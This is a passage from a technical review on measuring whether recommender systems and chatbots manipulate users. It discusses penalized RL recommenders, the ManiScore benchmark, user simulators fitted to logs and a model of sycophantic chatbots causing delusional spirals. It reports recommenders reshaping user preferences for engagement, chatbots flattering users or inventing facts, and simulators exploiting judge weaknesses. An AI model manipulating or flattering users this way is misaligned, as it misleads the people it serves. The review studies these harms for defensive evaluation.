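The simplest test compares the user's preferences with the ones they started with. It treats every change as suspect, including changes the user would have made anyway. Carroll and colleagues call this comparison very crude and warn that a system trained on it alone would try to keep its users' preferences static. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem in research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings. Penalizing departures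 from the starting state led agents to interfere with changes that had nothing to do with them. For a recommender, the result may simply be bad service, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's example of a user who independently develops an interest in politics but still sees little political content because the system relies on an old model of their tastes.

Carroll and colleagues therefore added a comparison with "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these are the changes a user would go through with direct access to all content and the ability to process it. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they used the changes that occur under a recommender that shows random slates. A random feed removes the recommender's choices from the comparison but still reflects whatever is in the catalogue, so on a platform full of conspiracy theories the "natural" shift might be towards believing them. *Challenges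 for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes a related point about agents in general, noting that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for an agent that is driving a car on a highway.

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the agent can also give the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back because it is penalized for any difference from a world in which it did nothing. A recommender that helped a user acquire a taste they wanted could similarly gain by reversing the change. Restarting the comparison from the user's present state at every step removes this incentive, but it also makes each past change part of the new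 starting point and removes the incentive to repair damage.

A third option is to compare the policy with a myopic one, which isolates the effect of planning. Both policies serve current tastes, but only the planning policy gains from changing them. A myopic policy can still change users a great deal, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where showing one agreeable item forever is nearly optimal. If both policies push users the same way, the comparison misses most of the effect. The tester also has to check that the baseline is myopic, because Krueger and colleagues found that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee it.

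None of these comparisons shows whether the user welcomes the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* makes this objection to the random-feed comparison. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that got him to like them would be penalized for moving him away from his starting preferences, or from those he would have had under a random feed, although it had done what he wanted. The paper argues that keeping someone in a preference they want to lose is also bad. It suggests telling users how a recommendation might change them and asking for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers, but concedes that a recommender could then try to change users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, too.

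### Users who choose convenient preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested their proposal on simulated users whose preferences follow a rule adapted from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), an economics paper by Bernheim and colleagues. At each step the user considers possible new preferences *v* and gives each one a value:

value of *v* = expected λ(*x*ᵀ*u*ₜ) + (1 − λ)(*x*ᵀ*v*)

where *x* is the next item the user expects to consume. The first term judges that item by present preferences and the second judges it by the new ones. With λ at 0.9, as in the experiment, present preferences have nine times the weight. The user then picks new preferences at random, with probability proportional to an exponential of this value, so more valuable preferences are more likely. For the first term to hold the user back, *x* has to be the item they would pick if they had the new preferences, which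 the printed formula leaves implicit.

Users expect future slates to look like the current one, but with its most common kinds of item even more common. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by narrowing the feed. Suppose a user at 130° is considering a move to 270° and always picks the best match available.

| Expected feed | Value of staying at 130° | Value of moving to 270° |
|---|---|---|
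| Items at both 130° and 270° | 1 | 0.9 × (−0.77) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.59 |
| Items at 270° only | −0.77 | −0.59 |

The user keeps the same preferences as long as the feed has something they like. Once it has only items at 270°, adapting becomes the better option because keeping the same preferences is worse than before, while adapting is worth the same.

In the choice model, β sets how reliably the user picks the best match. It varies with the user's current preferences, with a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate covers the whole circle evenly, the model gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per step for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°, who chooses more consistently. Both regions attract preferences, but users start around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, so most start closer to the region at 80°, where engagement is lower.

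Carroll and colleagues made the incentive to manipulate strong on purpose, so their results show whether the scores can detect manipulation, not how often it happens.

### Results with known preferences

The recommenders were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. At each step the recommender picks one of six types of slate, each centred on a different part of the circle. The discount factor was 0.99 for the long-horizon version and 0 for the myopic version.

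They also trained a penalized version of each, which loses reward for its distance from the starting preferences and from the natural shifts. If the two penalties have weights ν₁ and ν₂, engagement minus the penalties works out as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × (score under starting preferences) + ν₂ × (score under natural preferences)

The three scores had equal weight, with ν₁ and ν₂ each set to one third. The table shows the total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, when both training and scoring used the true simulated users.

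| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon policy gets the most engagement of the four. But the items its users picked had almost no value under their starting preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The policy had moved most users' preferences to one region of the circle, far from where they started. With a random feed, preferences drifted towards the other attractor but stayed fairly spread out. Carroll and colleagues ask how people would feel about the same pattern if the circle were a political spectrum.

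The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Its score of 1.99 under starting preferences was better than −0.08 but well below the 6.21 of the penalized long-horizon policy, so a tester who used the myopic policy as the only standard would have accepted a substantial shift.

The penalized long-horizon policy has the highest sum, but this is weak evidence that the sum is a good measure, since the policy was trained to maximize it. The better evidence is that its users' preferences stayed visibly closer to their starting point and to the natural path. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, although 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49.

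The recommender's choices also fitted users' starting preferences better than their current ones (6.21 versus 5.28). This suggests that it was partly serving tastes its users no longer had, which is the fault Kasirzadeh and Evans warned about. The distance from the starting preferences is then negative under this measure, so the intended penalty acts as a bonus.

### Results with a learned user model

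On a real platform, a tester would have to make the same judgment using only records of slates and choices. To check whether this is possible, Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 interaction histories of 10 steps each, then trained a model on 7,500 of them and checked its predictions on the other 2,500. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mixture of types 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates the rest of the time.

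The learned user model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The choice model, which the researchers assume they know, turns this distribution and the next slate into a prediction of the next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones. It never uses the true preferences.
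4. To test a new policy, the researchers sample a choice from the prediction, add it to the history and repeat.

They also trained versions that estimate a user's starting preferences from later behaviour, then estimate how those preferences would have changed with a different recommender. The comparison scores come from these estimates.

| Long-horizon policy | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
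| Unpenalized, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

In each pair, the learned model correctly ranks the penalized policy above the unpenalized one. Carroll and colleagues stress this result because it means a platform could compare policies without observing preferences. But the true scores within each pair are very far apart. The two penalized policies have similar true scores, and the model ranks them in the wrong order. The comparison also leaves out the myopic policies, so it doesn't show whether the learned model could tell a myopic policy from an unpenalized long-horizon one.

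The model also overrated the unpenalized policies. For the policy trained on the true users, it estimated scores of 1.28 under starting preferences and 2.05 under natural shifts, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. A tester who relied on these estimates and flagged only negative scores would have cleared the policy. The model underestimated engagement, at 5.58 instead of 7.49. Both errors would follow if the model underestimated how far the policy shifted users' preferences. A likely reason is that the logged recommenders changed the type of slate at random, so the logged data rarely included a user pushed in one direction for ten steps.

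The overestimate was larger for the unpenalized policy trained on the learned model, which had an estimated value of 7.17 and a true value of 3.36. Testers should therefore be cautious about using the estimates to measure how harmful a policy is, rather than just to tell which of two policies is worse, especially when a policy behaves unlike anything in the logs.

### When the choice model is wrong

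The method depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices. Otherwise, a change in clicks could come from a change in the user's tastes or in how carefully they choose. Carroll and colleagues argue that their problem would probably be too hard without an assumption about this. Even with the right choice model, different beliefs about a user's preferences can lead to exactly the same predicted choices.

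To test how much errors in the choice model matter, they gave the learner wrong values of β across the circle. Its preference estimates stayed close to those of exact inference with the true rules, but they got worse as the errors grew. A wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less accurately, so a platform could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

The effect of assuming the wrong choice model was tested only on estimates of preferences and choices, not on the scores of trained policies. It is therefore unclear how much an error in the choice model would affect the verdict on a recommender.

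### Manipulation Score and Preference Shift

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark called Mirror to compare how much recommendation algorithms manipulate users. Mirror first shows each simulated user every document on its own and records the probability of a click. These probabilities are the user's initial preferences, and the documents with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. Mirror then trains an algorithm on logged interactions, has it recommend documents to the same users, and calculates its scores.

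One score, the click-through rate (CTR), is the average probability of a click on a recommended document. Another, the favourite click-through ratio (FCTR), is the share of clicks that go to favourites. If a list has click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 and only the middle document is a favourite, CTR is 1.8/3 = 0.6 and FCTR is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

The Manipulation Score, or ManiScore, compares a list with an "unbiased" ordering of the same documents, which puts those that attract the user most at the start first. If U marks the unbiased ordering and D the list under test,

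ManiScore = exp( max{(FCTR_U − FCTR_D)/(FCTR_U + FCTR_D), 0} + max{(CTR_D − CTR_U)/(CTR_U + CTR_D), 0} )

The score runs from 1 to *e*², about 7.4. It rises when users click more, and when fewer of their clicks go to favourites. (One sentence in the paper reverses these directions.) For example, if the unbiased ordering has a CTR of 0.20 and an FCTR of 0.80, a list with a CTR of 0.25 and an FCTR of 0.60 scores exp(0.143 + 0.111), or about 1.29.

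Preference Shift compares the ranking of a user's favourites at the start with the ranking after several rounds, giving more weight to the top of the list. It is 0 if the two rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

In one of Mirror's four settings, users choose how to travel. A slow, cheap option looks better next to a decoy that is slower and more expensive. Putting this pair ahead of the user's favourite raised CTR from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut FCTR from 50% to 24%. When the researchers replaced the decoy with an ordinary option, moving the favourite down the list still cut FCTR from 45% to 21%, but CTR didn't change. The decoy therefore accounts for the extra clicks, but most of the drop in FCTR comes from position, because users are less likely to look at items lower down.

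Another setting uses a click model trained on web searches from the TianGong-ST dataset, with 35,000 queries and ten candidate documents for each. Zhu and colleagues compared three algorithms. DeepFM scores each document separately, LambdaFM uses the same network but learns from pairs of documents, and SetRank models how the documents in a list affect one another. Half of the training data came from an unbiased ranker and half from a "greedy" ranker that had access to the click model and always chose the order with the most clicks.

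| Ranker | CTR | FCTR | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1 |
| DeepFM | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.122 |
| LambdaFM | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.154 |
| SetRank | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.138 |
| Greedy | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.384 |

Their main finding is that a higher click-through rate does not mean a better understanding of what users initially preferred, and that it tends to come with more clicks on documents they did not favour. The abstract of the journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), weakens the first claim to "does not necessarily mean". The algorithms also behaved more like the greedy ranker when more of their training data came from it, although none of these three plans ahead.

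The table also shows a flaw in ManiScore. LambdaFM has the highest score of the three algorithms but gets almost the same number of clicks as DeepFM. The formula adds a penalty for a lower FCTR whether or not the list gains any clicks, so a ranker that misplaces favourites by mistake gets a higher manipulation score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LambdaFM's lower FCTR is not effective manipulation, but it still raises the score.

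They also conclude from this setting that real users can be heavily manipulated. But no person saw the rankings, so the experiment shows only that a click model fitted to people's records responds to the order of the list.

The other two settings run over several rounds. In one, which uses records from NetEase games, an unbiased recommender that followed users' initial preferences had a Preference Shift of 0.65, and a PPO recommender trained to maximize clicks had 0.77. Most of the shift happened even with the unbiased recommender, so the raw 0.77 would greatly overstate what the PPO recommender added.

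The remaining setting is adapted from RecSim's slate environment, where moving users towards better topics keeps them on the platform longer. A recommender that planned ahead had a CTR of 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for an unbiased one, but its FCTR was 28%, compared with 67%, and its Preference Shift was about eight times as large. Zhu and colleagues treat this as manipulation, while RecSim's builders counted it as a success. The results are consistent with both judgments, because the benchmark measures how far users moved from their initial preferences but not whether they were better off.

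## Fitting user dynamics to logged behaviour

Most simulated users in these tests change according to rules their designers chose. Researchers can instead calibrate the rules by fitting them to records of what real people did, then checking the predictions against records they held back. Platforms have many such records, but more than one explanation can fit the same record.

Suppose a log shows a reader clicking on more and more political stories. The recommender may have given the reader a taste for politics, or the reader may have had that taste from the start and the recommender took a few weeks to find stories that suited it. Both explanations can fit the log perfectly yet predict different behaviour under another recommender. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

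### One log, two kinds of reader

In this invented example, a news site shows each reader one political story a week for four weeks. It starts with broad coverage and narrows towards what it expects readers to like, so everyone sees an election report, then a foreign-affairs piece, then an interview and finally a satirical column. The click rates are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Two user models explain this record:

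- The changing reader treats all political stories alike. The chance of a click starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with every political story the site has already shown.
- The fixed reader never changes. The chance of a click is 0.2 for an election report, 0.3 for foreign affairs, 0.4 for an interview and 0.5 for satire, however many stories came before.

Under both models, the probability that a reader ignores the first two stories and clicks on the last two is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.112. Both models also give the same probabilities for the other 15 possible records, so data from a million more readers who saw the stories in this order would not help distinguish them. But if the site reverses the order, the models make opposite predictions.

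| Week | Story in the reversed order | Changing reader | Fixed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satire | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Interview | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Foreign affairs | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Election report | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The choice of model also determines whether a test finds an incentive to influence the reader. If the site can show local news instead of satire, with a constant click rate of 40%, the changing reader is the same as in the news-feed example, and a long-horizon policy gains by influencing them. With the fixed reader, the best policy shows satire from the first week and gains nothing by influencing them.

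Randomised exposure distinguishes the two models. If the site shuffles the order for 400 new readers, about 100 see satire first. The fixed model predicts about 50 clicks from those readers and the changing model about 20, and chance would rarely move either count by more than 10. If real readers show both effects, the site can estimate each one from the click rates for each kind of story in each week.

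Ordinary logs rarely contain this kind of variation. *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling* (2023) notes that people use recommenders outside randomised trials, and treats the earlier recommender as a confounder, a hidden influence that makes the preferences in the data differ from the true ones. There is also little data on each user. According to *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021), a platform may have billions of items, while each user has interacted with a few hundred at most. Recommenders fill the gaps with data from similar users, but this does not help when those users saw the same stories in the same order.

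Curmei and colleagues also warn that estimates of item features may be biased if users change while the platform collects the data. In the example, if the three earlier stories changed readers' tastes, a model that assumes fixed tastes will wrongly attribute the resulting clicks on the satirical column to the column's own features.

### Simulators fitted to clicks

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to learn a whole simulator from logs. It trains a behaviour model, which imitates the user's choices, against a reward function, which scores how much the user would value each item. Training adjusts the reward function to widen the gap between the scores of real and imitated choices, and the behaviour model to close it.

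Chen and colleagues prove that, with the form of randomness they mainly used, the contest is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded clicks most probable. If two explanations give the clicks the same probability, as in the example above, this training does not favour either.

In their model, the user's state summarises the items the user has clicked on. Their motivating example is a listener who has no interest in Taylor Swift, happens to hear one of her songs and then wants more. But a past click can also reveal an existing fan, and the fitted model uses the same numbers for both cases. The state also leaves out the other items on the page, so a user who chose a political story over sport has the same state as one who was offered only politics.

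They could not run an online experiment, so they fitted a second user model to 1,000 held-out users and tested their recommenders on it. With five items per page, a recommender that planned ahead got a click rate of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for one that used the same user model greedily. This shows that the gain carries over to a model of different people, but the test cannot reveal whether both models mistake discovery for change.

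### A test on a policy that was not in the log

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* compared its simulator's forecast with real users' later behaviour. When people join YouTube Music, an onboarding screen shows them artists one after another, and they select the ones they like until they stop. The researchers wanted to predict how a new method of choosing which artists to show would perform before trying it on the public.

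They used logged onboarding sessions and each user's listening over the following weeks, and took the artists a user later played most as that user's true tastes. The simulator has two parts, both recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it:

1. The first part generates a user, with a location, a type of device and a list of favourite artists.
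2. The second part generates the session. For each artist on the screen, it gives the probability that this user selects the artist and the probability that the user carries on.

The researchers first checked that simulated sessions under the old method had realistic lengths and numbers of selections. They then ran the simulator with a new method that favours artists with a high predicted click rate. The simulator had not been trained on any data from the new method. The table gives the change relative to the old method, with 95% confidence intervals.

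| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did, although the effects are small and all three intervals for selections include zero. In a later test of three settings of another method, the simulator ranked the settings in the same order as the launch data for artists selected, but not for artists shown.

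This is good evidence that a simulator fitted to logs can forecast the effects of a modest change in policy. The researchers attribute the success to varied training data and to a new method that was not radically different from the old ones. They suggest training on data from many past policies and looking for patterns that hold under all of them, which would partly make up for the lack of randomised trials. They also suggest trusting a forecast less the further the new policy is from the logged ones. This is consistent with the errors that Carroll and colleagues' learned model made on policies trained to change their users' preferences.

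The study is much less informative about preference dynamics, because each simulated user's favourite artists stay the same throughout a single short session. The researchers acknowledge that onboarding affects the first recommendations and therefore what people play, but expect this influence to fade over a longer period as users search for music themselves. That is reasonable if tastes are fixed, but if listening changes them, a longer period gives the recommender more time to shape the tastes that the simulator then treats as the user's own.

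### Labels from the end of the conversation

Developers who test chat assistants often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated. A common method is to have a language model label complete logged conversations, for instance "the user ends up frustrated", and then train a simulator to produce the user's messages given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method violates causal consistency, the requirement that what a user says now depends only on what has happened so far.

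The label contains information about the future, since poor answers from the old assistant in later turns may have caused the user's frustration. A simulator trained on the label learns to act frustrated from early on, even with an assistant that answers perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias.

In their worked example, a user asks for a recommendation and the assistant suggests one of two items. Real users buy item 1 80% of the time and item 0 20% of the time. The old assistant suggested each item half the time, so half of the logged conversations carry the label "purchase". Now a developer tests a new assistant that always suggests item 1:

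1. The simulator first draws a label from the logged proportions, so it decides to buy in half of the conversations.
2. It then acts out the label, whatever the assistant suggests.
3. The simulated purchase rate is 50%, while real users would buy 80% of the time.

The simulator therefore gives a purchase 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times its true probability, and the developer sees no improvement. The same mistake could ruin a test for manipulation, because simulated users conditioned on "ends up believing the claim" would make every assistant look about equally persuasive, including one that never mentioned the claim. The YouTube Music simulator probably has a mild form of the problem, since it infers users' tastes from listening that the onboarding session had already influenced.

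The bias also gets harder to correct as conversations get longer. In principle, an evaluator could correct it by weighting each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely it would be with real users. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every turn adds a variance of at least η to these weights, the total variance after *T* turns is at least (1 + η)^*T* − 1. In another of their examples, η is 0.125 for the first turn. If every turn added that much, the variance would be at least about 2.25 after ten turns. The variance grows even when the simulator has learned its training data perfectly, because the new assistant differs from the old one.

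They propose three repairs:

- Condition only on traits fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or knowledge.
- Have the simulator generate the user's current state, such as mood or intent, at every turn from the conversation so far, and then write the message.
- Give the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so that it can adjust to that assistant.

They tested the last two repairs on people shopping for shoes with assistants of different styles, training on nine styles and testing on four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, the standard simulator wrote 25.4, and a simulator with both repairs wrote 11.8. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance in simulated users' total word count was 7.19 times the real figure for the standard simulator, 1.44 times with turn-by-turn states alone, and 1.07 times with both repairs.

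The results on WildChat, a collection of general conversations with a chatbot, are more mixed. Real conversations averaged 4.31 user turns, compared with 7.37 for the standard simulator and 4.78 for the simulator with turn-by-turn states. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, and the two simulators did so in only 28.7% and 30.2%. Turn-by-turn states therefore largely corrected conversation length but hardly corrected this behaviour, although Tennenholtz and colleagues say that they resolve the distortions.

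Their experiment most relevant to manipulation combines the first two repairs. The evaluator sets the user's starting mood and a reactivity profile, which describes how the user's patience responds to what the assistant does. The profile is a form of preference dynamics applied to mood. The table shows the share of conversations in which users became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real users | Simulator told the user ends frustrated | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
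|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

Differences between assistants show up with the profiles but not with the outcome label. The average profile comes fairly close to real users. There are no human results to compare with the low-patience column, so it shows how the assistants would fare if impatient people behaved as the profile describes. The paper's proof that the method removes look-ahead bias also assumes that the simulator has learned how users respond.

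### Rewarding resemblance to real users

*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to pick the item a person picked from a list, given the person's profile and history. A stronger model first writes possible reasoning behind each choice, and the smaller model learns from the reasoning that leads to the recorded choice.

Each list has five items, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 22.7% to 55.0% on datasets where the researchers constructed the lists because the records did not include what people had seen. On the MIND news dataset, which includes the real lists, accuracy rose from 19.9% to 34.0%. Real lists are probably harder because a recommender has already chosen every item to suit the reader, while constructed lists contain some random items that are easy to rule out.

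The method also discards cases where none of the generated reasoning leads to the recorded choice, on the grounds that these may be accidental clicks. But someone whose tastes had just changed could also make such choices, so the filter may remove some of the evidence needed to model changing preferences.

For conversations, matching one recorded reply is a questionable target, since the same person could have said many different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for being hard to tell from the real user. A language-model judge sees the user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 how likely it is that the simulated one is real. If *s* is the rating,

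reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

The reward stops rising at 5 because a simulator that the judge rates as much more human than the real person is probably exploiting a weakness in the judge, as happened in the researchers' early experiments.

Wang and colleagues compared the Turing reward with a reward for saying roughly what the real user said. They asked 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs of real and simulated ones. On chat data, participants chose the simulated reply 57% of the time after training with the Turing reward and 50% after training with the similarity reward. On Reddit comments the figures were 50% and 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% suggests that the simulated replies fit people's idea of a user better than the real ones did. Wang and colleagues also caution that a simulator may learn to exploit flaws in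 the judge, a problem their human test only partly addresses.

### Right clicks, wrong preferences

Both methods evaluate one response at a time, given a history that real people produced. But testing for manipulation requires knowing how a user would change over many steps with a system that is trying to change them. A simulator could sound human in every message and still be persuaded far more easily than people are, or never be persuaded at all. Wang and colleagues' judge would detect this only if a single reply looked out of character.

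Scoring whole sequences of clicks would not close the gap either, because a changing user and a fixed user can be indistinguishable even when the platform randomises what it shows. Suppose a reader's chance of clicking on the next political story is

(1 + clicks so far) / (2 + political stories shown so far)

In the first population, a reader's chance of clicking a story starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a click and falls to 1/3 after an ignored story, so every response changes the reader's taste. In the second population, each reader has a constant chance *p* of clicking, and the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of two clicks in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in the first population. In the second, it is the average of *p*² for *p* from 0 to 1, which is also 1/3. Every other sequence of responses, whatever its length, also has the same probability in both populations.

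A platform that controls only when political stories appear can never tell these populations apart, and a recommender trained on clicks would learn the same policy from either. But in the first population, readers who start out identical develop very different tastes because of chance early clicks, while in the second nobody's tastes change. A score for preference shift would therefore flag a recommender in one simulator but not in the other, even though both simulators predict clicks perfectly.

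The platform would have to randomise what people consume as well as what it offers. For example, it could autoplay a political video to randomly chosen readers and see whether they become more likely to click on the next one. If watching counts as a click, the chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under the first model and stays at 1/2 under the second. Curmei and colleagues note that such experiments need either access to a real recommender or carefully designed small studies with volunteers. Small studies are easier to arrange but are usually too short to show how tastes change over months.

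## Whether a perfectly rational user can be manipulated

The simulated users described so far change by rules that a designer chose or fitted to data, and these rules may not match how real people change. Some researchers instead simulate a user who reasons perfectly. This user has beliefs instead of tastes and updates them by Bayes' rule, which probability theory prescribes for revising beliefs given new information. If a system can mislead even this user, careless reasoning can't be the only reason manipulation works. The designer still has to decide what the user believes about the system, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

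Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds of a claim = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, her odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false raises her odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

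### A prosecutor who has to tell the truth

Economists have studied whether someone can benefit from informing a rational person who fully understands their aims and methods. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. She and the prosecutor both start out believing it is 30% likely.

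The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose, and he has to report the result truthfully. His best investigation always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
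|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. With no investigation she would convict nobody, and with one that always revealed the truth she would convict 30%.

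The judge's beliefs remain right on average, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit that rationality places on the beliefs a sender can produce. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once her belief reaches 50%. He never raises it above 50%, because she already convicts at that level. Since her average belief has to stay at 30%, he can bring her to 50% at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. If she would convict without his evidence, he would gain nothing.

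The example depends on the prosecutor's commitment to report whatever he finds, which US law partly imposes by requiring prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A receiver would be more suspicious of a sender who could run more tests and hide the results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) therefore separates the receiver's "naive belief", which assumes that she has seen every result, from her actual belief, which allows for concealment. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that weaker commitment never helps the sender, so no other form of communication could get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time.

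### A user and an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot makes no such commitment, and its users may not know how it chooses what to tell them. Journalists and support groups have reported people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, became certain of outlandish ideas, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A common explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user says. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether sycophancy could have this effect on a user who reasons perfectly.

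The user is unsure about a fact *H*, which is either 0 or 1, for instance whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. The truth is always *H* = 1, and the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. A user who is 70% confident that *H* = 0 says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
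3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever most supports the opinion that the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations for eleven values of the sycophancy rate π, which ranges from 0 to 1, with 10,000 runs per value. They counted the runs that had a "catastrophic delusional spiral", meaning that the user became at least 99% confident in the falsehood at some point. The chatbot is not programmed to convince the user of anything. Because its strategy is written into the simulation, the experiment shows how sycophancy affects a user but not whether training would produce it.

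Chandra and colleagues varied the kind of chatbot and what the user believes about it. One kind of chatbot can invent facts when it is being sycophantic, while a truth-bound one can only choose between the two real facts. A naive user believes that the chatbot always picks a fact at random. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic but not how often, so this user starts by treating every sycophancy rate π as equally likely and estimates π and *H* together from the replies.

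| | Chatbot that can invent facts | Truth-bound chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Significantly more spirals from π = 0.1 upwards; half of all runs at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still significantly more from π = 0.1 upwards |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; significantly above the π = 0 level for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Fewer than for naive users; significantly above the π = 0 level from π = 0.2 upwards |

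For the naive user, each reply that supports the falsehood multiplies its odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. She therefore becomes more than 99% confident in it once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. At π = 1 an inventing chatbot echoes her, so she learns nothing about the world from its replies, and by symmetry about half of the runs end at the false belief.

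At lower values of π, the outcome depends on whether a false belief can sustain itself. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood states it almost every time. An inventing chatbot then supports it with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than half once π exceeds 1/6. The truth-bound chatbot can support it only if at least one of its two facts points the wrong way, which happens 64% of the time, so its threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42. Below these thresholds a false belief tends to wear off, although it can pass 99% first. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots, above both thresholds. Those measurements used medical and mathematical questions, so the rate in long personal conversations could be quite different.

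To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did for naive users at every π above zero. Agreement does more damage than random error because the user's next message depends on the belief that the last reply strengthened.

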